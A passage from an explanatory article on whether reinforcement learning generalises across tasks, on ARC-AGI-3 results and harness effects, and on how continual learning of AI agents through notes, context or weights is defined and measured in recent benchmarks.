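Some subjects seem to transfer worse than others. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. This is the impression of one person, who sells other kinds of task, but it fits the finding that practice at coding and search alone didn't make DeepSeek's model better at using tools. A researcher at a smaller lab told Barber and Denain that a good set of tasks should draw on common skills, which would help with transfer.

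Moonshot, a Chinese lab, removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model then scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% when trained with the material. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

The model kept 48 of the 57.5 points by which it could have beaten its predecessor. Most of a model's ability on this test apparently comes from other skills, presumably programming and a general ability to work through long problems. But the share of the test that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, and the tasks it failed are probably the harder ones. A lab that wanted the best possible model at hacking would still want to train it on hacking tasks. It's also hard to remove a subject completely, because ordinary code and articles about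 fixing security flaws contain a lot of information about exploiting them. The 81% score is therefore an upper estimate of what a model would achieve with no related material at all.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Two papers from 2025 started much of the current argument about what RL teaches. One of them, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), compared RL with imitation of example answers. In one game, the model had to combine four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL improved the model's play under the changed rule, while imitation made it worse. This is a fairly small step, since the game was otherwise the same. The experiments with agents show that RL can also damage other skills.

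In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts succeeded. Models trained with RL did better than the original models with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when both had a large number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and had made some of its rarer solutions less likely.

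There were two main replies to Yue and colleagues. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected that a model with hundreds of attempts at a maths problem will sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the RL-trained model did better than the original. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) argued that the earlier training runs were too short and too narrow. After much longer RL on more varied tasks, its model solved some problems that the original could not solve in any number of attempts. Yue and colleagues may well have described the training of early 2025 correctly but not found a limit on RL in general.

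Mehta and colleagues' results give a small example of both effects. They ran GLM 4.6 on Toolathlon's 108 tasks three times before training and three times after. Reliability improved more, with the number of tasks solved in all three runs rising from 10 to 19. The number solved at least once rose from 32 to 38, though the original model may have solved some of those six additional tasks if given more attempts.

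Whether training teaches a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable matters less to an employer than to a theorist. A model that files an expense claim correctly one time in three is not much use. Training that makes it succeed every time is useful to the employer, even if the model could already do the task sometimes.

### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026 by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is meant to test how well models do at tasks they can't have practised. It has 135 small turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning by trial and error. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all the games, while the best of the leading models at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.37%.

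The scoring makes such numbers look worse than they are. For each level, the formula is

score = (actions a person needed / actions the model needed)²

with a maximum of 1. The person is the second best of ten first-time players. If that player needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1%, although it has won. A score below 1% can therefore include some clumsy successes.

Scores on the standard setup then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in November. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

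#### What the setup contributed

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% in the standard setup to 99.9% in the adapted one. The weights were the same in both, so the gain did not come from more training. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the adapted setup preserves its earlier reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. The much weaker GPT-5.6 Sol went from 7.8% to 38.3% with the same change, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, considers such settings fair as long as they are available to all customers and were not designed for ARC-AGI-3.

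An early test illustrates his objection to software built for particular games. Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's builders knew and 0% on one they didn't.

The way a task is presented also affects performance. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five of the public games to text, keeping the logic as similar as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.37% on the benchmark at launch, cleared every level of all five. The model could evidently already work out rules of this type in March. Its low score came partly from difficulty reading pictures and reasoning about space, and must also have come partly from using too many moves.

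#### What practice on similar games could explain

The labs haven't published what their models trained on, so outsiders can't say exactly how much practice contributed, but there are good reasons to suspect it contributed something. Leading labs now had a famous benchmark, 25 public games to study, and methods for turning such games into training environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, warned that developers had trained models for its predecessors until even carefully designed tests became easier.

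The best evidence concerns Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format was public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much more over the older Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3 than on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says one would expect this pattern from training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

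Researchers also have trouble ruling out that a model already knew the test tasks. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect results for recent OpenAI models on the benchmark's 25 public games. The experimenters hid the names of the benchmark and the games, but the models were released after the games and might still have recognised the games from how they behaved.

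The official scores are stronger evidence, since they come from games that ARC Prize has not published. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. According to ARC Prize, it turned each new game into a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. It would be very hard to do this by remembering other games, so the model must have been learning the rules as it played.

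But it may have learned *how* to learn such rules by practicing extensively on similar games. Tufa Labs, which won ARC Prize's own competition, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with an open system that runs offline, Faisal reports. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on the standard setup, but the tests were not identical, so the similar scores are only weak evidence that the systems perform equally well. Still, a team that prepares specifically for this sort of game can apparently do well without a leading lab's general-purpose model.

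Practice on similar games could plausibly explain much of the rise on the standard setup, but almost none of the jump from the standard setup to the adapted one. Even on that reading, the models have generalised to new software of the same kind, learning it from scratch each time without instructions. Someone would want that ability in a model facing an unfamiliar expense program, but it may not extend to a different kind of work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. So a model that is excellent at discovering the unstated goal of a game can still be poor at discovering the unstated goal of a request.

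### Longer tasks

RL on tasks that take weeks would be slow and yield very few scores, so labs would like training on shorter tasks to carry over to longer ones.

Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a post from 2025, argued that this was already how the early agents worked. OpenAI's Deep Research could use millions of tokens on one report, but OpenAI described training it on tasks with a browser and code. The post inferred that RL had made the model more reliable at the separate steps, such as finding a source or running a calculation, and that the longer behaviour came from instructions and from letting the model run for longer. If so, practice on short tasks helps with longer ones mainly by reducing errors. That can help a lot, since a model with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time, and one with a 0.5% chance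 does so about 61% of the time. But it doesn't teach the model to notice, weeks into a task, that its original plan was wrong.

Patel suspects that RL on short tasks doesn't necessarily generalise to long ones. He takes a hint from Dario Amodei's explanation of why models get worse with very long contexts. Amodei said one possible cause is that a company trains a model at one context length and then serves it at a longer one. Patel asks how training on office tasks could prepare a model to build a business from scratch if training on short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones.

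He says he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is. Amodei was talking about the length of the text. A model could do badly with a million tokens simply because it had rarely been trained on so many at once, and it would then struggle to answer questions about a long novel as much as to run a long project. The remedy would be more training on long contexts, which is expensive, but labs know how to do it. Poor judgement over a long project would be a different problem, and we can learn little about it from the remark.

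*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* includes a more direct test. After practising in the generated environments, the model ran a simulated online business it had never practised on. The simulation covered 365 days and included several storefronts, customer returns, unexpected market events and late payments. The model completed all five runs, and its average result was 3.4 times that of the same model before training. This was the longest of the outside tests and showed the clearest improvement. Five runs are not many, and a good result may depend heavily on avoiding one or two ruinous decisions. Still, the result goes against the idea that skills from other environments are useless on long tasks.

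### Domains that a model can replay

Patel's broader claim is that a task needs more than a clear way to check the result before models will improve at it quickly. They also need to be able to attempt it over and over from the same starting point. He calls such a domain "grindable". A thousand copies of a model can all try to fix the same bug, each in its own container, and nobody else notices. They can't all go through the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect them and block them. (According to Barber and Denain, Amazon has in fact blocked most AI agents, and has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool.)

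Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why models have improved more slowly at computer use, meaning operating ordinary programs and websites through the screen, than at coding. Checking whether a model ordered the right item is as easy as checking whether its code passes the tests. He acknowledges other reasons for the gap. Pretraining data contains much less good material about using a screen than about writing code, and images fill up the context quickly, with an hour of video taking about a million tokens.

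The way RL works supports his view. GRPO needs several attempts at the same task, and a real event usually allows only one. If a model handles a customer's refund request badly, the lab can't have the customer repeat the request to collect more attempts. Liu and colleagues similarly note that most data from released products records one attempt per task, often by an older version of the model.

The history of computer use supports his explanation less clearly. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, up from 42.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 four months earlier. That isn't slow by most standards, but it is consistent with his explanation. He expects computer use to improve a lot once models can write accurate copies of websites themselves, and OpenAI had by then bought hundreds of such copies. He would therefore predict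 fast progress after labs got replayable copies, but so would someone who thought the problem had been a lack of data or interest. The progress in computer use therefore doesn't really show which explanation is right.

The harder cases are tasks that nobody can copy well in a training environment. Patel mentions starting a company, winning a court case, trading profitably and helping a candidate win an election. The result may take months to arrive, and it depends on other people who react to what the model does. The real world can't be reset to see whether a different opening argument would have won. Labs hope that enough practice in many different environments will produce a general skill that also works on these tasks.

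The experiments so far, including those with the simulated business and DeepSeek's invented tools, suggest that a model can benefit from training without practicing in the exact domain where it is tested. However, all the tests were software with fixed rules, and the model could usually learn the result of an action almost at once. Simulated customers don't hold grudges, and simulated competitors don't copy the model's best idea, unless somebody programs them to. Skills could therefore transfer very well between simulations but much less well to a real setting such as an election.

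## What counts as learning on the job

A model learns on the job if, after release, it gets better at a job from the experience of doing it. For example, no lab can build a faithful copy of an election, but a model that worked on a real campaign might get better at campaigning. People mostly accept something like this definition, but they disagree about whether a saved note counts as learning or whether the model's weights have to change.

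### A formula for the update

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark that gives agents series of related professional assignments, use one formula for all of these cases:

(θ, s) → U(θ, s, e)

Here θ (theta) stands for the model's weights, and s is the saved state, which is whatever the system keeps outside the weights to guide its later work, such as notes or written procedures. The experience, e, covers the commands the model ran, their results, and any corrections or grades it got. U is the update procedure, which uses the experience to turn the old weights and state into new ones. It could be a training run on thousands of computers, or the model adding one line to a file.

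In the example of the expense program that rejects a receipt until the claim has a project code, e is the two failed claims and the error message. If the model saves a note about project codes, only s changes, so the update is (θ, s) → (θ, s′). If the company trains the model on the record of that day's work, θ changes, and there may be no note.

Zhao and colleagues count the records in an application as part of the environment, so expense claims belong to neither θ nor s. An agent can therefore fill a database with expense claims without learning anything from doing so.

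The formula also covers updates that make a system worse, since a false note changes s too. The definition therefore adds that updates should improve later work while preserving useful earlier abilities. Learning also requires something to persist. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses this requirement to distinguish learning from thinking for longer. A model that drafts twenty answers and picks the best one may do better on that question, but doing so doesn't change how it approaches the next.

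### Four distinctions

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues start with a frozen model, whose possible responses to a given input have the same probabilities for every user, today and next month. Learning within a session changes how the model responds only until the session ends, while saved files and changed weights can change it permanently.

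The improvement can also be stored in text or in the weights. This doesn't determine how long it lasts, since a note can last for years and a change to the weights can last for seconds. A person can read, correct or delete a note, which is hard to do with a change spread over billions of numbers. But a note only helps if the system finds it and puts it into the context, while changed weights affect everything the model does.

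A company can keep separate notes or weights for each customer, or pool what it learns from all of them in one model. When the learning is stored in weights, pooling is much easier, because training needs so much data. Patel observes that the online-learning products shipped so far have all had to learn the same thing from many users. But much of what an employee learns in six months, such as which manager approves travel, is useless at other companies, and some of it is too confidential to pool.

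Finally, either the model or its engineers may control how it learns. Zhao and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy. At the first level, fixed rules determine what the system learns from, when it updates and what it keeps. At the second, the agent makes those decisions itself, and at the third, it can adapt its way of learning to an unfamiliar field without people designing a new procedure. The top two levels concern research, and at the fifth the agent chooses its own problems. Zhao and colleagues place products such as Claude Cowork and Codex at the first level, with signs of the second.

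Hou and colleagues are stricter about steering. Programmers often write a file of rules for a coding assistant and keep improving the file as the project changes. The assistant gets better, but Hou and colleagues think the programmers did the learning. This is only partly right, because employees also learn from being corrected. A corrected system has learned if it turned the correction into a rule itself, rather than having a person write the rule for it.

 

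### Related terms

Continual learning is the broadest of the research terms. It covers updates to θ, s or both, as long as the system builds on what it knew. Online learning refers to the timing of updates. The system answers, gets feedback and updates repeatedly as work arrives, and it can update either notes or weights.

In test-time training, a system builds a small training exercise from its current input, such as predicting each next word of a long document, and uses it to adjust some of its weights or an adaptive memory. This contributes to continual learning only if the system keeps the adjustment. One version, which *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests against seven other methods, resets the weights before each new input.

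### Hard cases

| Case | What changes | How long it lasts | Who benefits | Who steers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent rereads its own notes | Saved text | Across sessions | Usually one customer | Mostly the model |
| A company retrains an autocomplete model daily on everyone's clicks | Weights | Across sessions | All users | Engineers |
| A company trains a new version on last quarter's logs | Weights | Across sessions | All users | Engineers |
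| A model holds six months of work in its context | Context | As long as the context survives | Usually one customer | Mostly the model |

The agent with notes learns when it writes a useful note. When it rereads the note, it applies the lesson but learns nothing new. Writing the note clearly counts as learning under the formula, but not under the strict view that learning means changing weights. Transformer compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. But if he acts on the clues and stops making the same mistake, an employer would have little reason to care where the clues are stored.

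The autocomplete model and the new version look identical in the table, but Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases from continual learning because a release is a deliberate, one-off act by the developer. They are interested in systems that adapt continuously and automatically. The autocomplete model, which is updated daily, meets that test, although it learns only what its engineers chose to measure.

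The difference between learning on the job and periodic retraining is a matter of degree. An *AI 2027* co-author, replying to Patel, described a gradual path in which a lab trains its model on real work every week and eventually every day. The difference still matters to a customer. With quarterly releases, the deployed model repeats its mistake for three months because it doesn't improve while working. Its successor, which has learned from experience on the job, may stop making the mistake.

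The model with six months of work in its context also counts as learning on the job, since Zhao and colleagues include the current context in the saved state. Its session has never ended, and deleting the context would return the model to the state it was in on its first day.

### Whether saved notes are enough

Someone who accepts that notes count as learning can still doubt that they could ever produce a good employee. Patel made the best-known argument for this doubt in a post on his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never played, reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel argues that nobody will learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions become.

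Patel found that when he wrote an essay with a model and rewrote its first few bad paragraphs, its later suggestions improved, but the model lost what it had picked up about his style when the session ended. Summarizing a session didn't reliably preserve what the model had learned. Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement it had worked out with him because the summary left out the reason for it.

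The analogy works best for skills that are hard to put into words. It is weaker for much office work, because the next session starts with everything the model learned in training. That makes it less like a beginner than like an experienced saxophonist joining a new band, who may only need to know that this band plays the bridge slowly. The optimization was also lost partly because the written note was bad, though it's hard to know when writing one which reasons will matter later.

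The opposing view is that a long enough context makes both summaries and weight changes unnecessary. If an employee needs six months to become useful, the model could keep all six months of experience in its context. Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted in Transformer, expects scaling up existing systems to give something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year. *Prosaic Continual Learning* adds that newer models use their notes more sensibly, although Kimi K2.5 still tends to bring up irrelevant ones.

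Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read roughly 20 million tokens in 125 working days, 20 times what Anthropic's current models accept. If limits grew 30-fold a year, they would close that gap in less than a year. But advertised limits have hardly been growing that fast lately, since Google's old Gemini 1.5 Pro already accepted about two million tokens. At the 320 kilobytes per token that Patel calculated for Llama 3 70B, the working record of one employee's reading would take up 6.4 terabytes. Newer designs need much less space per token, but a thousand hours of video would come to about a billion tokens.

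Patel's other objection would apply even if memory were unlimited. People get good at a job by compressing what happened into intuitions, not by remembering every day in detail, and he thinks the compression itself helps them generalise. Hou and colleagues also expect problems with very long contexts, because models attend unevenly to what is in them.

In a reply to the 2025 post, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that RL on real work could resemble human learning more than Patel allowed. People notice when something went well or badly and adjust, and a model could do the same. Current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt regards these as differences of degree. He also thought that better in-context learning was a very plausible route, and that something other than a lack of learning on the job was holding models back on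 most useful tasks.

Some researchers take positions in between. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* calls the boundary between context and weights artificial, since changes in a brain's connections can last anywhere from milliseconds to a lifetime. Its author thinks notes, retrieval and occasional training on their contents might be enough, or that something more basic might be missing. *Position* (2026) argues for a modular memory that combines both kinds of learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompt-only methods fall short in most of its settings, but it tested them on a model with only 8 billion weights, which may be much worse at using notes than commercial models.

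Notes are probably enough for facts and rules that someone can state, but much less reliable for taste or judgement, so their usefulness depends on the job. By Patel's demanding standard, an AI video editor should understand his preferences after six months as well as a person would. In 2025 he gave a 50% chance that AI would learn this way across all white-collar work by 2032. Someone who expects continual learning much sooner may be using a lower standard.

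### Measuring it

Suppose an agent's success rate on expense claims rises from 60% to 80% over a month. It may have learned something, or the later claims may have been easier. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running the same system twice, once with its accumulated past and once starting every item afresh:

gain on item t = score with the past − score without it

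The difficulty of an item affects both scores, so it largely cancels out. If the experienced agent and the fresh copies both go from 60% to 80%, the gain is zero. If the work gets harder and the fresh copies fall to 40% while the experienced agent stays at 60%, the gain is 20 points.

The test also needs to include something worth remembering. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic names, where electronics prices are in cents and other prices are in dollars. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores better for using fewer. An agent that remembers the price formats doesn't have to query for them again. Halfway through, a reorganisation of the database makes some of the agent's knowledge wrong, so relying on memory can start to hurt its performance.

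Asawa and colleagues also divide the gain by the room for improvement, which is the maximum score minus the score without a past. Going from 60 to 80 out of 100 achieves half the possible gain, and so does going from 90 to 95. This adjustment matters when comparing models that practised different amounts before release, because practice in a copy of the database would raise a model's score without a past and leave less to gain on the job, even though the model had become more useful.

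In *Continual Learning Exam*, with one submission per assignment, the median system passed the second assignment in 50% of the series where it had passed the first, and the fifth in 75% of those where it had passed the fourth. This rise may not come from learning, because a system reaches the fifth assignment only in series that suit it. Zhao and colleagues say that crediting the results to knowledge kept from earlier tasks would require a matched run that resets the harness before each task, which the paper does not include.

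The control should differ from the agent being tested only in having no access to past experience. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) uses the average of five runs without memory as a shared control for every method tested on the same model and task. This saves money, but a method with better basic instructions could beat the control without having learned anything.

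When an update changes a model's weights, the natural control is the checkpoint from before the update. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares the updated model with that checkpoint on tasks it has not yet trained on, and also checks whether later training has damaged earlier skills. Notes need the same checks. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes a system whose notes helped at first, but after a model had rewritten them too many times, the system did worse than it would have with no memory.

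## Learning from context and notes while the weights stay fixed

A model with fixed weights can still get better at a job if its harness saves something useful from each task and puts it back into the context later. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this in a simulated bank. The researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they used, so they have an interest in a good result. But they published their data and described each step in enough detail for others to check.

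### From a mistake to a saved rule

The agent answers the bank's customers in a chat, and another model plays each customer from a hidden script. The agent can look up and change the bank's records, but it has to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents. It succeeds only if it leaves the records in exactly the right state.

The agent learns from a conversation in five steps:

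1. Before acting on a request, it searches its saved rules for similar cases. At the start there are none.
2. After the conversation, it receives feedback. This is either a bare verdict (right or wrong) or, if the agent failed, a verdict plus a list of the actions it should have taken.
3. The agent writes one rule of the form "when a customer is in this situation, do that", copying any important values exactly. If it has a correction to work from, the harness first marks where its actions departed from the right ones.
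4. The memory system rejects poor or harmful rules, merges duplicates, and files the new rule under a question that an agent might ask in the same situation.
5. When a later customer has a similar problem, the agent's search brings the rule back into the context, where it affects the next action like any other text.

The agent can't save a rule in the middle of a conversation. Otherwise a confident mistake could enter the memory before any feedback arrived.

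Each agent attempted 97 tasks four times, finishing a full round before starting the next. This is the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Model | No memory | Memory, verdicts only | Memory, corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

The 39.7% average for Claude Sonnet 5 includes the first round, when the memory had no lessons about the task at hand. With memory, Sonnet 5 passed 26 tasks in that round and 48 in the fourth. Without memory, it passed 22 in the first round and did not improve.

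The corrections came from the benchmark's grader, which always has the right answer. Few customers could list the correct actions for a bank clerk, though an expert reviewing a failed case might. Verdicts are easier to get, but models learn much less from them. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, it solved 5 at least once when it learned from verdicts and 22 when it learned from corrections.

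One objection is that the memory was just an answer key, since every task came up four times and the correction after a failure contained the solution. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves a little differently each time, so the agent has to recognise that an old rule applies. They also gave each model the other's rules. Mistral Large rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with Sonnet 5's rules, passing the 24.8% that Sonnet 5 scored without memory. Sonnet 5 rose to 31.4% with Mistral's. The rules were evidently clear enough for a different model to use, but they were still about the same 97 tasks.

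The first round gives some evidence of whether memory helps with new tasks. By the last tasks in that round, an agent's memory held lessons from most of the others. Yet Sonnet 5 passed only four more tasks than it did without memory, and Mistral Large only three more, which may be luck. Tablan and colleagues think memory helped so little because each task depends on its own rule, so a lesson about one doesn't help with another. If so, the agents learned to handle cases that recur, and the experiment can't show whether they would also get better at banking in general.

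Even with notes on recurring cases, Sonnet 5 failed about half the tasks in the fourth round, although it had received the right actions after every earlier failure. To use a rule in memory, the agent must search for it, see that it applies, and then carry out every step correctly.

### Learning a pattern instead of an answer

Asawa and colleagues designed Continual Learning Bench so that remembering old answers would not help much. An agent works through a sequence of different problems that share a hidden pattern, and it does better if it discovers the pattern and uses it. The database with cryptic names and inconsistent prices is one of six such sequences:

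| Domain | Sequence | What an agent can learn | What changes partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 40 questions | Table names and data formats | A migration alters tables and columns |
| Software | 19 bug fixes | Where the relevant code and tests are | The work moves to a second repository |
| Radio | 90 scans | Which channels have a transmitter, including silent ones | More transmitters become visible |
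| Disease | 20 reports from 5 studies | How patients' traits affect survival | Each study measures and names traits differently |
| Poker | 120 hands | The opponent's fixed habits | The opponent's style changes four times |
| Sales | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates and the effect of prices | The agent sees a different store each year |

Two or three experts in each field reviewed the tasks for realism and confirmed that there was something to learn. Asawa and colleagues tried to choose patterns that a model could not have learned in pretraining, so they invented the disease and the furniture retailer. The bug fixes are a partial exception because they come from two public repositories that a model may have seen.

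Some changes are real, and others only look real to the agent. The database migration makes old facts wrong, but the radio transmitters were there all along, so an agent should keep what it knew and add to it. In poker, two opponents return later, which tests whether the agent remembers how to beat them.

The main score divides an agent's gain by its room for improvement, as described earlier:

normalised gain = (average with the past − average without it) / (maximum − average without it)

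Suppose agent A averages 0.20 out of 1 when it starts every problem afresh and 0.50 when it keeps its memories of earlier problems. Its normalised gain is 0.30 / 0.80, or 37.5%. Agent B goes from 0.60 to 0.70, for a gain of 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%. If B's memories had instead lowered its average to 0.50, its gain would have been −25%.

Agent A learned more, but an employer would rather have B. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report a normalised reward, which measures every system against the score of GPT-5.4 without any history. If that score were 0.30, A's normalised reward would be 0.20 / 0.70, or 29%, and B's would be 0.40 / 0.70, or 57%.

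#### Results

The simplest way to keep the past is to leave the whole history in the context. Claude Code and Codex, two coding harnesses, do this until the history gets long and then condense it. In the notepad system, the model keeps rewriting a set of notes for itself. Mem0 extracts facts automatically and brings back the ten that seem most relevant at each step, while ACE updates a playbook after each problem. These are the results for the two models that Asawa and colleagues tried with several systems:

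| System | Model | Gain | Reward | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $39 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $32 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $63 |
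| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14 |

Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest gain and the highest reward, and most of the purpose-built memory systems did clearly worse. Mem0 matched full history on gain, but its reward was lower because GPT-5.4 started from a lower score when it ran inside Mem0. The margins of error are wide (±3.6 points for the best system's gain and ±5.7 for Claude Code's), so the order of the top two could easily be due to chance.

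The 25.4% gain is an average of very different results. Asawa and colleagues' raw scores imply gains of about 71% in sales, 25% in databases, 24% in radio, 23% in software, 7% in disease and 3% in poker. Sales accounts for nearly half of the combined gain. There, an agent that retains information from earlier tasks can combine several years of data from three stores, while one that starts fresh has only one year from one store.

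The 25.4% figure also makes the agents look worse than they are. To get the maximum score on the database questions, an agent would have to answer all 40 correctly without a single exploratory query, even on the first question, when it has never seen the database. On the software tasks, it would have to fix every bug in a single step. Nobody could learn that fast, so part of the gain counted as possible can't be achieved. Asawa and colleagues do not yet have scores for people, so it's hard to say how far short of human learning the agents fall.

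The current leaderboard from Asawa and colleagues has the same 12 systems and no newer models, but some of its averages differ from the paper's. Sonnet 4.6 with full history now ties with Claude Code at a gain of 24.1%, and Mem0 beats full history on GPT-5.4, 22.4% to 18.9%. The case against purpose-built memory is therefore weaker than it first seemed, although full history still has the best reward for both models. Sonnet 4.6 dates from February 2026, and nobody has reported how current models do on this benchmark.

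Full history also had the advantage of fitting in the context, which it would lose in a real job. Even the longest sequence, 120 poker hands, is much shorter than six months of work. Once a history outgrows the context, the model needs summaries, notes or a search system, even if they work less well.

### A test with realistic assignments

*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to ordinary professional work. More than 50 practitioners wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments, or levels, in the same job, for a total of 600. In one task, the agent works for a team whose chips use an old version of a processor design, and each assignment draws on the earlier ones. The agent first lists what has changed in newer versions and which bug fixes matter. Then it diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, gets the result through a security review, and writes a notice for customers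 about chips already sold.

The agents' weights stayed fixed, but they kept their saved notes and skills from one task to the next. An agent reaches the next level only if its work meets every item on a checklist. The average checklist has 19 items at level 1 and 37 at level 5. One version of the exam allows a single submission, while in the other an agent that fails is told which part of its work was at fault and gets one more try.

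Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code performed best among 17 combinations of model and harness. It passed 42.2% of the levels with one try and 47.7% with two. With two tries, it completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. The median combination passed level 1 in 62.5% of tasks and completed all five levels in only 8.3%.

These scores do not separate learning from prior skill. Suppose an agent learned nothing but had a 76% chance of passing any level it reached. It would pass level 1 in 76% of tasks, the first two levels in 58%, and all five in 25%, or about 47% of levels overall. Opus 5 passed all five levels in 23% of tasks and 47.7% of levels overall. It may still have learned a lot, because the checklists get longer and an agent might have to learn just to keep its pass rate steady. Only a matched run with a reset harness could distinguish these cases, and the exam does not include one.

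Other comparisons in the exam have a similar problem. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 27.0% to 40.2% when it got feedback and a second try, but a second try would help even an agent that ignored the feedback. Level 5 refers to files from earlier levels in 84 of the 120 tasks. Those files stay in the workspace whether or not the agent remembers making them, so a good spreadsheet from level 1 can help at level 5 without any learning.

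The choice of harness had a large effect, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. The researchers ran six models in two harnesses, and with two tries the models averaged 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Better notes may explain some of the gap, but a harness also runs the agent's tools and manages its context. Newer models did not always score higher. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 30.7%, compared with 33.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and used almost twice as many tokens.

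### When the past misleads

In poker, five of the twelve systems on Continual Learning Bench won less when they kept their experience from earlier hands than when they started each hand afresh. The worst case was Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad, which won 115 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over the 120 hands, compared with 317 when it started afresh. The most likely explanation is that it kept applying its notes about one opponent to the next. With the same notepad, Sonnet 4.6 had the best result of any system on the sales task, where growth rates stay the same from year to year.

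Agents can also make mistakes that don't come from their notes. Asawa and colleagues describe one that overreacted to its latest result. After scoring 0.945 on a sales forecast, it decided that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York. It then predicted flat sales of about 228 a year for the next five years and scored 0.936. Next, it concluded that it had underestimated demand for the same bed frame and predicted that sales would rise from 321 to 580. The long-run growth rate, which the agent needed to learn, hadn't changed.

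Another agent had useful knowledge but did not apply it. By the fifteenth disease report, it had seen earlier studies with data on family history, a protein marker and tests of mental function. The new study lacked these data, and 28 of the 36 patient groups depended on them. The agent decided that those groups' definitions belonged to another study and submitted the same survival estimate for all 28. It earned almost nothing for the report.

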